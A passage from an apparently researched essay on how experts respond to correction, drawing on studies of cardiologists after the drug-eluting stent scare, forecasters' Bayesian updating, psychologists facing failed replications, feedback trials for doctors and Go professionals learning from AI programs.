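In most experiments on feedback and advice, participants had little at stake. Doctors' decisions matter much more, and medical records cover years of them. Most studies of these records compare doctors by age, years in practice or number of patients treated, not by measured skill.

### A safety scare over heart stents

Cardiologists can widen a blocked heart artery by inflating a small balloon inside it and then inserting a stent, a mesh tube that holds the artery open. The body's reaction to a bare-metal stent sometimes blocks the artery again. Drug-eluting stents release a drug that makes this less likely. Vastag, in *Stents Stumble*, describes an audience of cardiologists giving a standing ovation to the first large study of these stents, in which every treated artery had stayed open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved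 the new stents in 2003, and they soon had as much as 90% of the market, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Resisting change in the face of negative news?*.

Then in 2006 a researcher presented an unpublished analysis of four trials at a European cardiology congress. Of the patients with one brand of drug-eluting stent, 6.3% had died or had a serious type of heart attack, compared with 3.9% of those with bare-metal stents. The main worry was blood clots inside the stent, which are rare but cause a heart attack or death in up to 80% of patients who get them. The FDA (2006) stated its position that September but announced no new policy. New data suggested a small increase in clots, but the FDA said in a later update that it did not have enough information to draw conclusions.

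In December, a panel of outside experts advising the FDA linked the stents to more clots, heart attacks and deaths when doctors used them outside the approved conditions, according to MDedge's *Off-Label DES Raise Thrombosis Risk, Panel Warns*. California Healthline's *Panel Recommends More Warnings About Drug-Eluting Stents* reported that the FDA estimated at least 60% of procedures with the new stents were on patients with more complex conditions than the approval covered. Within a few months, the stents' market share fell to about 60%.

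Doctors should have followed this correction only partly, by continuing to use the new stents for simple blockages and becoming more cautious with complicated ones. The alarm also turned out to be exaggerated. Avdic, von Hinke and colleagues (2019), in *Information Shocks and Provider Responsiveness*, point out that the original analysis combined trials with different follow-up times, left out some types of heart attack, and found a significant difference for only one of the two brands. When other researchers reanalysed the trials of that brand patient by patient, they found no significant difference.

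The case is still a useful test because doctors insert both kinds of stent the same way. They didn't have to relearn any movements, so motor habits can't explain a slow response.

### What experienced cardiologists did

Staats, KC and Gino's *Maintaining Beliefs in the Face of Negative News* (2018) used records of 146,998 stent procedures by 399 cardiologists in Pennsylvania between 2003 and 2008. Before the warning, each standard deviation of experience made a cardiologist 6.3% more likely to choose a drug-eluting stent, so the experienced doctors were evidently not attached to the older device. After the warning, cardiologists in general used the new stents less, but they were still 2.8% more likely to choose one for each standard deviation of experience. Cardiologists whose colleagues were more experienced were also more likely to keep using the new stents.

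Emory University's *The impact of behavioral bias on decision-making* says that experienced cardiologists were more likely to continue using the stents, but they had also used them more in the first place, so they may not have cut back less. Suppose an average cardiologist went from 90% to 60%, as the market did, and that the percentage differences for experience apply directly to these shares. A cardiologist one standard deviation more experienced would have started at about 96%. If 2.8% was the whole of the remaining difference, that cardiologist ended at about 62%, a bigger cut than average. If it came on top of the original 6.3%, the cardiologist ended at about 66%, a cut of 30 points, which matches the average. UNC Kenan-Flagler does not make clear which is right, but either way experience mattered much less than the warning did.

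Avdic and colleagues have described this result in opposite ways. In 2019 they wrote that the more experienced cardiologists responded faster, but in a later version of their paper they wrote that these cardiologists responded more slowly. The confusion may come from another finding, that experienced doctors discounted the bad news more rapidly as time passed. Newer evidence was more reassuring by late 2007, so doctors who went back to the stents then may have been responding to a second correction rather than failing to stick with the first.

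UNC Kenan-Flagler suggests that the cardiologists relied on their own and their colleagues' experience instead of the FDA's findings. If so, that experience was a poor guide to the risk. In Sweden, where cardiologists typically placed about five stents a month, 0.9% of patients had a clot in the stent within a year. A doctor working at that rate would see about one clot every two years. If a new stent raised the risk by half, the doctor would see one extra clot about every four years, too few to notice. Hundreds of uneventful procedures could make a cardiologist feel sure that the stent was safe, even though they are weak evidence about a risk this small.

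The published paper also reports two laboratory studies, which were meant to show that feeling like an expert causes people to resist bad news. Nothing here relies on them. In 2023 other researchers alleged that Gino had falsified data in several other papers, which Gino denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors state who collected the data for their joint papers, KC and Staats both say that Gino had no part in collecting the data on cardiologists, and Staats adds that Gino did not analyse or review it. Both say that Gino was involved in collecting the data for the two laboratory studies, that they never had access to the raw data from those studies, and that they are not sure whether they have what they need to reproduce the results.

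The hospital records show what the cardiologists did but not why. Experienced cardiologists may have treated different kinds of patients, for example, or correctly judged that the warning went too far.

### Swedish doctors who waited

In *Do responses to news matter?*, Avdic, von Hinke and colleagues (2024) studied the same stents in Sweden and also looked at what happened to the patients, using records of 51,939 patients and 121 cardiologists from 2002 to 2011. The Swedish market changed even more abruptly than the American one. Drug-eluting stents rose to about 60% of all stents by 2006, fell below 10% within a year, and recovered after new national guidelines in late 2007 explained which patients should get them.

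The researchers measured how quickly each cardiologist adopted the new stents between 2002 and early 2006, when nearly all the news about them was good. They called the slowest quarter "slow responders". Patients of these doctors were 13% less likely to have a heart attack within a year of the procedure. About 5.6% of all the patients had one, so the difference is roughly seven fewer heart attacks per 1,000 patients. Death rates over the whole period did not differ significantly. In the early years, patients of the slow responders had fewer clots in their stents but more arteries that narrowed again, as one would expect if more of these patients had bare-metal stents.

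It is unlikely that the slow responders simply had healthier patients. Swedish patients can't choose their hospital cardiologist and usually get whoever is on duty. Avdic and colleagues also used doctors' decisions once the guidelines were in place to estimate how suitable each patient was for a drug-eluting stent. The two groups' patients were almost equally suitable (0.34 and 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1).

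The slow responders seem to have chosen better. Their average error was 0.31, compared with 0.43 for the other cardiologists, where 0 would mean full agreement with later practice. They also used stents less often in patients for whom the guidelines later advised against it. But these choices explain only part of why their patients had fewer heart attacks. The difference remained after the guidelines, when cardiologists' choices of stent had become more alike, so the slow responders may have been better doctors in other ways.

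Age, experience and number of patients did not predict how quickly a cardiologist took up the stents. The average age was 48 among the slow responders and 49 among the rest. The groups differed mainly in where they worked. Of the slow responders, 59% were at teaching hospitals, compared with 11% of the others. Avdic and colleagues suggest that doctors at such hospitals may be better at weighing new evidence, or may hear about unfinished studies before others do. If they had heard about problems early, their slow uptake was a response to evidence that other doctors did not yet have.

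### Good news and bad news

The Swedish doctors were slow to respond to good news about a new device, while the Pennsylvania study was about bad news. The Swedish results therefore do not show that the experienced doctors in Pennsylvania were right to keep using the stents.

Good news about a new stent is a kind of correction, since it implies that the old stent is inferior. But a doctor has good reason to wait before switching. The old stent has a long record, and the first trials of a new device usually involve a narrow group of patients, so results often get worse with wider use. Waiting a year denies some patients a benefit but doesn't expose anyone to an unknown danger. After bad news about the new stent, the safer course is usually to go back promptly to a device with a long record. A doctor who trusts long records should therefore be slow to adopt the new stent and quick to drop it,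 while one who dislikes any change should be slow both times.

Avdic and colleagues (2019) sorted 105 Swedish cardiologists by how quickly they responded to each kind of news. The table shows how much more often each group's patients had a complication within three years than the patients of doctors who were slow to respond to both kinds. About 25% of all patients had a complication in that period.

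| Response to good news | Response to bad news | Cardiologists | Extra complications, 2002–2011 | Extra complications, patients treated during the scare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 39 | – | – |
| Slow | Fast | 14 | 3.8 points | 4.5 points |
| Fast | Slow | 13 | 1.7 points | 0.6 points |
| Fast | Fast | 39 | 2.1 points | 4.0 points |

Most of the cardiologists were either slow to both adopt and abandon the new stent or fast to do both. Part of this pattern must be arithmetic, even though it looks like a difference in temperament. A doctor who used the stent in only 20% of patients could not cut its use by more than 20 percentage points, and so was bound to look slow to abandon it.

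During the scare, patients did worse with the doctors who dropped the stents quickly. This is partly because patients with bare-metal stents more often need a second procedure, which the researchers counted as a complication. Patients of doctors who were fast both times also had more heart attacks, by 2.4 points, but patients of doctors who were slow and then fast did not. Two of the groups are very small, and the published version of the paper leaves this analysis out. Still, the results are what we would expect if the warning was exaggerated. The fast doctors might well have had better results with a warning that later evidence confirmed.

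Many doctors respond less to bad news than these cardiologists did. Avdic and colleagues cite a review of 20 years of FDA safety messages, which found that some had strong, immediate effects but many had delayed effects or none. They also cite a study of how doctors responded to a finding that a combination of two drugs did not work for patients with diabetes. On average doctors prescribed the combination less, but many prescribed it more.

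### Years in practice and quality of care

The stent studies concern one device, but reviews of doctors' experience cover many treatments. *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) is the older of the two reviews from the first section, in which performance usually fell with years in practice. How often it fell depended on what the studies measured. In all 12 studies of medical knowledge, doctors who were older or had practiced longer knew less. They also did worse, at least partly, in 15 of the 24 studies of diagnosis, screening and prevention, and in 14 of the 19 studies of treatment. Only seven studies looked at what happened to patients.

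One of the knowledge studies comes close to testing whether doctors accept a correction. John Ayanian and colleagues asked 1,211 doctors about drugs for heart attacks, including lidocaine, which doctors had routinely given to prevent dangerous heart rhythms until research discredited the practice. Doctors under 40 were less likely than older doctors to believe in the discredited treatments and more likely to believe in the ones that worked. Since the older doctors also lagged on the effective treatments, they may have been less up to date rather than defending their old practices.

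Other studies in the review gave mixed results. Doctors who had practiced for more than 20 years were less likely to prescribe aspirin for stable angina (chest pain caused by narrowed arteries), but age made no difference to their use of two other kinds of heart drug. In a study of diabetes care, older doctors were more likely to order a recommended urine test. Another study found that doctors gave the most appropriate care when they had practiced for 6 to 15 years, so performance may rise early in a career and fall later.

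Choudhry and colleagues suggest that older doctors may have more trouble with changes like shorter hospital stays than with a new technique that fits what they already know. This resembles Dane's idea of entrenchment, though the review did not test it. The review also treats age and years in practice as interchangeable, so it can't separate the effects of ageing from those of experience. Researchers who found no link with experience may not have reported it, which would make the decline look more consistent than it is.

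Choudhry and colleagues also predicted that the gap might shrink, because medical schools had begun to put more emphasis on research evidence and the doctors they trained would eventually be the older ones. The later review, *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality*, covers studies from June 2004 to November 2020. It found more positive than negative links between experience and quality, which fits the prediction. But the two reviews covered different mixes of measures, so training may explain little of the difference between their results. The clearest result in the later review was that more experienced doctors provided safer care, especially in surgery. It found no firm evidence for other aspects of quality.

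In *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 17 studies and more than 7 million patients, Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026) also found a different pattern in surgery than in other care. Patients of older surgeons were generally less likely to die, although the differences in deaths from the operation itself were inconsistent and often not significant. In the three studies of non-surgical care, patients of younger doctors had lower death rates.

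One possible explanation is that surgeons depend more on skills that improve with practice, while other doctors depend more on knowledge that goes out of date. Another is that surgeons whose results get worse stop operating, which would leave only the good ones among the oldest. Heybati and colleagues rated none of the 17 studies as having a low risk of bias, and the age cutoff for an "older" surgeon ranged from 45 to 65.

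### Older doctors and busy doctors

*Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017) is one of the largest studies of non-surgical care. It covers 736,537 hospital admissions of patients aged 65 or over and the 18,854 doctors who treated them. The doctors were hospitalists, who work only with hospital patients and usually in shifts, so a patient's doctor depends largely on who is working that day. The researchers compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for differences between patients.

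| Doctor's age | Patients who died within 30 days |
|---|---|
| Under 40 | 10.8% |
| 40–49 | 11.1% |
| 50–59 | 11.3% |
| 60 or over | 12.1% |

If the doctors themselves caused the difference, moving patients from doctors over 60 to doctors under 40 would prevent one death for every 77 patients moved. But the pattern depended on how many patients the doctors treated. Among doctors with fewer than 90 admissions a year, each extra 10 years of age multiplied the odds of death by 1.19. Among those with more than about 200, the figure was 1.01, which was not a statistically significant increase. If 11% of a 40-year-old doctor's patients died in each group, these figures would imply a death rate of about 15% for a 60-year-old with few patients and just over 11% for a 60-year-old with many.

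So age alone does not seem to make doctors worse. Seeing many patients may keep their knowledge and skills fresh, but Tsugawa and colleagues point out that declining skills could also lead doctors to treat fewer patients, either by choice or because their colleagues encourage them to.

The difference may also come from training. Hospital medicine became a specialty only in the 1990s, so many of the older doctors probably began in general practice and moved to hospitals later, while the younger ones trained for hospital work. If training explains the difference, today's 35-year-olds may do as well at 65 as they do now.

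Less experience is not always an advantage. *Perceptions of Clinical Experience and Scientific Evidence in Medical Decision Making* cites evidence that patients of hospitalists with a year or less of experience were more likely to die than patients of hospitalists with more than two years.

Doctors with many patients don't always give better care, either. In *Primary Care Physician Characteristics and Low-Value Care Provision in Japan*, Miyawaki, Mafi and colleagues (2025) studied 1,019 doctors who ran clinics alone. They counted how often the doctors provided 10 kinds of treatment or test that do little or no good, such as antibiotics for colds. A tenth of the doctors provided nearly half of these, and these doctors were more likely to be older and to have many patients.

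The Japanese doctors had less reason to notice that anything was wrong. Patients with colds get better with or without antibiotics, so a doctor could prescribe the drugs to thousands of people and never see a sign of a mistake. A hospitalist whose patient unexpectedly gets worse at least has a reason to ask why. Time pressure and financial incentives may matter too, since the busiest third of the Japanese doctors saw at least 52 patients a day and Japanese clinics earn more by providing more services.

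### What each kind of record can rule out

Suppose a 62-year-old doctor still gives lidocaine to every heart attack patient. The doctor may have read the evidence against it and refused to believe it, which would be rigidity. Or the doctor may have learned the treatment at medical school and never heard that the advice had changed. For many years, older American specialists in internal medicine had less pressure to find out, because their certifying board required regular re-examination only of those who first qualified in 1990 or later. The doctor may also have read about the change and forgotten it with age, or may see only two heart attacks a year and have had no reason to look it up. If researchers judge the doctor by how many patients die, the doctor may look bad only because the patients were sicker.

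| Evidence | Patient mix | Few patients | Ageing | Outdated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of doctors' knowledge | Ruled out | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Stents in Pennsylvania | Possible | Ruled out | Possible | Unlikely |
| Stents in Sweden | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Deaths in US hospitals | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Knowledge tests involve no patients, so differences in patient mix can't explain their results. The Pennsylvania study measured experience by how much work a cardiologist had done, so the doctors who kept using the stents were not short of practice. Outdated training is an unlikely explanation in both stent studies, because the device was new to everyone and the news about it was hard to miss. In Sweden, age and number of patients did not predict how quickly cardiologists adopted the stents, although a study of 121 doctors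 could miss a small effect.

The Swedish study therefore rules out the most alternative explanations, and in it the doctors who changed more slowly had better results. The US hospital study has far more patients and found a larger difference between young and old doctors, but it measured deaths rather than responses to new evidence, so it can't show that rigidity caused the difference.

A convincing test of rigidity would need a warning that later evidence confirmed, and a measure of each doctor's skill from before the warning. Researchers would also have to know that every doctor had heard the warning. Hospital records hardly ever show who heard it, but researchers can control who does in trials that give feedback to some doctors and not to others.

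## How forecasters and scientists revise their beliefs

When people state their beliefs as probabilities, researchers can calculate how much they should change those beliefs in response to new evidence. This is hard to do with hospital records, which show the treatments doctors chose but not how sure the doctors were. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made such calculations for political experts in a project that ran for almost 20 years, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), 284 specialists made about 29,000 predictions for the project.

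### Holding experts to their own numbers

To test whether experts revised their beliefs enough, Tetlock needed three probabilities from each of them before an event: that their own view of the situation was right, that a given outcome would occur if it was right, and that the same outcome would occur if the main rival view was right. After the event, Bayes' rule gives the odds the expert should now place on their own view. These are the original odds multiplied by the probability of what happened under that view, divided by its probability under the rival view.

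Suppose an expert on a military government is 80% sure that the army is united rather than split, which is odds of 4 to 1. The expert gives the government a 90% chance of surviving the next two years if the army is united, and a 30% chance if it is split. The chance of the government falling is therefore 10% if the army is united and 70% if it is split. If the government falls, the odds should shrink by a factor of seven, to 4 to 7, and the expert should be only 36% sure that the army was united. If the government survives, the odds should triple to 12 to 1, and the expert should be 92% sure.

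The experts supplied all the numbers, so they could not complain that someone else had set the standard. They still fell well short of it. Tetlock sorted them by thinking style into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review that goes through the book chapter by chapter, gives the figures. When their forecasts were wrong, hedgehogs moved 19% of the required amount and foxes 59%. When their forecasts were right, hedgehogs moved 80% of it and foxes 60%. For the expert on the military government, this would mean:

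| | Required change | Hedgehog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government falls | 80% to 36% | 80% to 72% | 80% to 54% |
| Government survives | 80% to 92% | 80% to 90% | 80% to 87% |

Both kinds of expert revised their beliefs too little, but the foxes fell short by the same proportion whether they had been right or wrong. The hedgehogs' pattern is more harmful because they learned from success and hardly at all from failure. In this example, the expert should expect the government to survive 78% of the time. Over many such forecasts, a fox would, on average, lose confidence if fewer than about 78% came true, while a hedgehog would lose confidence only if fewer than about 46% did. Hedgehogs could therefore do much worse than they predicted and still become more confident in their views.

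### Who fell short, and what they said about it

Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the participants in Tetlock's study typically had a doctorate and an average of 12 years' experience. They forecast much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but barely better than someone who gave each of the three possible outcomes the same probability. Neither years of experience nor forecasting within their own field made them more accurate. Thinking style did make a difference, and foxes were more accurate than hedgehogs.

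Many of these people forecast too inaccurately to count as expert forecasters, however much they knew about politics. The results therefore show that credentials don't prevent rigidity, but they are weaker evidence about whether skill causes it. One hint that knowledge can make some people more rigid is that hedgehogs who specialised in a subject did notably badly on long-range questions about it. LeCompte takes this to suggest that hedgehogs become less flexible as they learn more. Similarly, *Forecasting tournaments* reports that experts with a high need for closure (a strong wish for a definite answer) were especially likely to exaggerate how well they had done on long-range forecasts in their own field.

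Knowledge could do this by supplying excuses. LeCompte lists seven that the experts used. They said the conditions attached to the forecast had not been met, that an unlikely outside event had interfered, that the forecast had nearly come true or would come true later, that politics is hopelessly unpredictable, that they had made the safer mistake, or that they had been unlucky. A specialist who knows every faction in the army can make most of these sound convincing.

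Some of the excuses must have been true, but bad luck is a poor reason for ignoring Bayes' rule, because the calculation already allows for it. For example, the expert on the military government had said it had a 10% chance of falling even if the army was united. Many experts also said that their own failed forecasts had almost come true, but Collins reports that almost none made the same allowance for their rivals. When Tetlock gave credit for near misses, only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes, according to LeCompte.

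Experts also misremembered their forecasts, recalling higher probabilities for what later happened than they had actually given. Someone who remembers a wrong forecast as nearly right sees nothing to correct, so they are failing to notice the mistake rather than refusing to accept it. Foxes did this too, though less than hedgehogs.

Foxes were more easily swayed than the stubborn hedgehogs by scenarios they had only imagined. In one exercise, Tetlock asked experts about the possible break-up of Canada, first as a simple question and then as a set of detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and economic downturns. The scenarios covered every outcome, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 158% on average and to 209% for foxes. When the experts then had to adjust their numbers to total 100%, the foxes did not return to their original forecasts,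 although they had learned nothing new about Canada, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

### Small steps in a forecasting tournament

Tetlock's experts were mostly answering a survey with nothing at stake. From 2011 to 2015, he and other researchers ran the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Volunteers gave probabilities for world events and could change them until the outcome was known. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed how 515 of the volunteers revised their forecasts on 481 questions.

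The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the square of the gap between 100% and the probability given to the correct answer. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 2, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. Skill in this tournament was real, because people who did well on one half of the questions tended to do well on the other half (correlation of 0.75). Atanasov and colleagues used one half to measure how people revised and the other half to measure how accurate they were:

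| How forecasters revised | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Often, in small steps | 0.29 |
| Often, in large steps | 0.37 |
| Rarely, in small steps | 0.39 |
| Rarely, in large steps | 0.43 |

The typical forecaster made one forecast per question and revised it once, by about 20 percentage points. The "superforecasters", whom the project picked from the top 2% each year, made about five forecasts per question and revised them by about 11 points at a time. By then they were working in teams, which may explain some of the difference.

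These forecasters revised in small steps because their first forecasts were already more accurate than other people's and needed less correction. This is what the optimal weight implies, so small steps need not be a sign of stubbornness. Frequent revision was unrelated to the accuracy of a person's first forecast, but it was the best predictor of an accurate last one.

Telling people to make smaller revisions would therefore probably not help them. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each revision had been larger or smaller. About 65% of the forecasters would have scored better with larger revisions, and 25% with smaller ones. But making everyone's revisions 20–30% larger would have improved the average score by only 0.3%.

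A second test suggested the opposite, that most forecasters moved too much. It compared how much people's forecasts moved in total with how uncertain they had been at the start. Only those who took small steps moved about the right amount. Both results could be correct if people often overreact to news that turns out not to matter and underreact to news that does.

These results are among the best evidence that skilled people can be easy to correct, because the researchers measured skill directly and the most skilled people revised most often. But they don't show that revising often made anyone skilled. Frequent revisers also clicked on more news links, knew more about politics and scored higher on a test of open-mindedness, so they may have forecast better because they worked harder or were more curious. However, people who often re-entered the same forecast were slightly less accurate than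 people who rarely did.

The tournament also tested a different kind of correction from the one in Tetlock's book. Its forecasters were mostly adjusting to news before the outcome was known, whereas the political experts in the book had to admit afterwards that their view of a country might be wrong. Small updates suit questions on which evidence arrives gradually. Atanasov and colleagues mention clinical drug trials as a setting where it arrives in a few large pieces. A cardiologist who moved only 11 points after a decisive trial would be making a mistake.

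### Psychologists and failed replications

Scientists get strong evidence about a well-known finding when someone repeats the experiment with many more participants. Psychologists have done this often over the past 15 years, and many famous results have not held up. Three large projects retested a total of 51 prominent findings, and about 55% replicated.

*Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Alabama, tested whether psychologists change their minds when they see replication results. It used findings that other researchers were about to retest, most of them in one of these three projects. The 1,096 participants ranged from graduate students to professors. Each read summaries of up to three published findings and estimated the size of each effect and the probability that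 it was real, meaning larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. A year or more later, after the replications were finished, they read the results and gave new estimates. McDiarmid used Bayes' rule to calculate what each person should have concluded from their starting beliefs and the replication results.

When the replication should have made the psychologists less confident, their average belief that the effect was real fell from 63% to 28%, short of the warranted 5%. When it should have made them more confident, their belief rose from 68% to 80%, short of the warranted 97%. So on average they made about 60% of the warranted change when the replication counted against a finding and 40% when it supported one. If they had been defending published findings, we would expect the opposite. Tetlock's hedgehogs did show the opposite pattern, updating readily when they were right and hardly at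 all when they were wrong.

Other results also count against the idea that the participants were protecting their beliefs. Half of them had predicted how they would respond to various possible results, and when the real results came, they changed their beliefs slightly more than they had predicted. Participants who had believed in an effect showed little sign of becoming more critical of a replication's methods after seeing it fail. Those with a personal stake in a finding lowered their belief in it more than others did, mainly because they had started out more confident. Among participants who had started out equally confident, those with a stake ended up very slightly more confident than the others.

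Part of the shortfall may be justified. McDiarmid's calculation assumes that a replication tests exactly the same effect as the original, and a psychologist could reasonably doubt that. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance that the replication had not tested the original effect at all, and so told them nothing about it, would be right to go from 63% to 28%. A 40% chance is a lot of doubt, but smaller doubts would still explain some of the gap. Participants who gave the replications the best possible ratings came closer to the standard but were still too confident, ending at 17% when they should have ended at 4%. On the other hand, psychologists may have guessed that the study was about changing one's mind, and moved further than they would have in private.

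The study offers little evidence on whether expertise or seniority made people harder to correct. McDiarmid asked participants to compare their knowledge of confirmation bias and motivated reasoning with that of other psychologists. People who claimed to be experts on these biases updated as much as everyone else, so knowing about bias apparently neither helped nor hurt, although participants rated their own knowledge. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about intellectual humility moved their beliefs slightly further in the right direction. McDiarmid also recorded each person's career position, but reported no comparison between professors and graduate students.

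### Whether science advances one funeral at a time

Many people would expect the professors to do worse. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up", not because it convinces them. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, the radio station CAI (2019) traces the remark to Planck's frustration with eminent colleagues who resisted his ideas about quantum mechanics. Planck's own career doesn't fit his remark well, though, since he received the 1918 Nobel Prize in Physics for that work and lived for almost 30 years afterwards.

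His remark combines two claims, that established scientists don't change their minds and that fields move on when they die. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier disputes the first. Joseph Priestley never accepted Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry, but Mercier regards him as very much an exception. Once Lavoisier had a theory that explained the main facts, most chemists accepted it within years, and plate tectonics went from speculation to textbooks in about 12 years. That second figure depends on the starting date, because Alfred Wegener had argued in 1912 that the continents move, and geologists took about half a century to agree. But Wegener could not explain what moved them, so much of that resistance may have been reasonable.

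Examples like these are easy to pick selectively, so counting many cases gives better evidence. In a passage quoted in *Age and science*, Darwin looked "with confidence to the future, to young and rising naturalists", who he expected would judge his theory impartially. In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this by examining when British scientists accepted that species evolve. The small minority who still rejected it after 1869, ten years after *On the Origin of Species*, were almost ten years older on average than those who had accepted it. But among the scientists who did accept it, age was unrelated to how quickly they did so. Darwin was therefore right about the last few holdouts, but a scientist's age was a poor guide to how they would respond to the theory.

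The history of plate tectonics supports Planck's claim even less. The sociologist Peter Messeri found that older geologists adopted the theory sooner than younger ones. One possible reason is that a geologist with a secure job and reputation risks less by backing an uncertain theory.

A more recent study, described in the magazine Diverse, suggests that scientists are more likely to try out newer ideas earlier in their careers. Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya searched biomedical papers for newly coined terms and checked how long the scientists who used them had been in the field. But a scientist can accept a new idea without working on it. A 60-year-old biologist who has spent decades building a laboratory around one method may be convinced that a newer method is better, and still have good reason to leave it to younger colleagues, who have more time to benefit from switching.

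The strongest evidence for Planck supports his second claim. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened to life-science fields when a star researcher died prematurely. The star's collaborators published less in the field afterwards, while scientists who had never worked with the star published markedly more. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

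This shows that a field can change direction after a star scientist dies, but it doesn't show that the star had been unable to change their mind. The researchers counted who published in each field and did not measure what the star believed. Suppose a leading researcher on a certain protein reads an outsider's paper, finds it convincing and adopts its method the following year. Other outsiders may still stay away because they expect the star's group to reach every important result first, or because they think the star's former students will review their papers and grant applications. If they enter the field when the star dies, the publication figures will look the same as if the star had rejected every new idea.

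## Conditions and training that keep experts open to correction

Among the working conditions and kinds of training that may help keep experts open to correction, feedback has the best evidence, because researchers have tested it on working professionals in hundreds of randomised trials. Trials of varied practice and structured reflection are much rarer, and most used students or junior doctors. The evidence for humility comes mainly from surveys.

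### When experience shows people their mistakes

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published the results of a years-long effort to settle their disagreement about expert intuition. Klein had studied nurses and fire commanders whose quick judgments were often right, while Kahneman had studied the mistakes people make when they trust their first impressions. They agreed that an expert's intuition is a form of recognition, and that it deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough for the same signs to point to the same outcomes and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A nurse who suspects that a baby has an infection soon learns whether the suspicion was right, but someone who predicts world politics decades ahead has neither a regular environment nor prompt feedback.

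Kahneman and Klein also agreed that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because a mistaken intuition feels the same as a sound one. People can have good feedback on one part of their job and poor feedback on another. A psychotherapist sees at once how a patient reacts to a remark, but may never learn how the patient is doing five years later. A therapist who becomes equally confident about both will give too little weight to corrections about long-term results.

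Prompt feedback can also mislead. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) distinguishes the setting where people learn from the setting where they apply what they learned. An environment is kind if the information in the two settings closely matches, and wicked if it does not. Suppose that 75% of applicants would do a job well. A manager who hires at random will see three out of four succeed, and will never find out that the rejected applicants would have done just as well. Hiring more people this way would make the manager more confident without improving their judgment.

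Hogarth's favourite example is an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. The doctor felt each patient's tongue without washing hands in between, and so gave them the disease.

These ideas come from reviews of earlier work rather than trials and are mainly about how people become accurate. But they would explain why a heavy caseload seemed to help older American hospital doctors but not Japanese clinic doctors. Good feedback helps people notice that something is wrong, though it can't make them accept it.

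### Trials of feedback to doctors

In audit and feedback, someone measures how often a health professional follows recommended practice and shows them the result. The latest version of Cochrane's review *Audit and feedback*, from 2026, covers 292 randomised trials completed by 2020, most of them with doctors. The trials usually concerned prescribing or ordering tests. They show which doctors received the correction, which hospital records do not.

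The effects of feedback are mostly small. In the 177 trials that compared feedback with a control group on yes-or-no measures, the median gain in recommended practice was 2.7 percentage points. At least a quarter of the results showed no improvement, and another quarter showed a gain of 8.6 points or more. When the reviewers gave larger samples more weight, the average gain was 6.2 points.

Suppose a group of doctors gives a recommended drug to 60% of the patients who should get it. A gain of 2.7 to 6.2 points would close about 7% to 16% of the gap to 100%. People in the advice experiments moved further than this on average, but they only had to type a new number. A doctor has to remember the change in every relevant appointment, often with a patient who expects the old treatment. So some doctors whose prescribing barely changed may have fully accepted the feedback.

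The details of the feedback seem to matter. It worked better when it:

- described the individual doctor and not the whole team
- compared the doctor with top performers or a benchmark
- came through a respected colleague whom the doctor already knew
- involved discussion as well as written results
- included a specific plan for improvement

Comparing doctors with their peers' average had no significant effect, perhaps because half of them learn that they are already above it. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller gains, possibly because organisers repeat it mainly when a problem is hard to fix.

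Most of these findings are less well supported than the overall result. The trials randomly assigned doctors to receive feedback, but the use of a respected colleague or an action plan was not randomly assigned across trials, so trials with these features may have differed in other ways too. Trials that directly compared versions of feedback support showing doctors how they compare with their peers and helping them identify the most important problems.

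Cochrane also found larger gains where performance was low to begin with. Doctors who already follow a guideline 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points, so their smaller gains don't show that good doctors resist feedback. The analysis did not compare doctors by years of experience. Audit and feedback clearly helps people notice a gap in their work, and an action plan probably helps them change what they do.

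### Go players and a better teacher

Professional players of the board game Go have had much better feedback since 2017. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In February 2017, Leela became the first publicly available program stronger than any human. Professionals could now enter any position and see their chance of winning after each possible move.

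*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. After strong Go programs appeared, the quality of the players' decisions rose. They also became more willing to leave familiar play, making more moves that nobody had played in the same situation before. These new moves had previously been worse than familiar ones by about 0.61 points on the researchers' scale, but the difference fell to 0.09 after the programs appeared.

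In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) studied 1,241 professional Go players from 2015 to 2019. For each player's first 15 moves, they measured how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the best move found by the Go program Leela. Before Leela became available, the average loss was 2.47 percentage points per move. Afterwards, it fell by about 0.76 points, or roughly 30%. Players may not use programs during professional matches, so they must have learned something beforehand.

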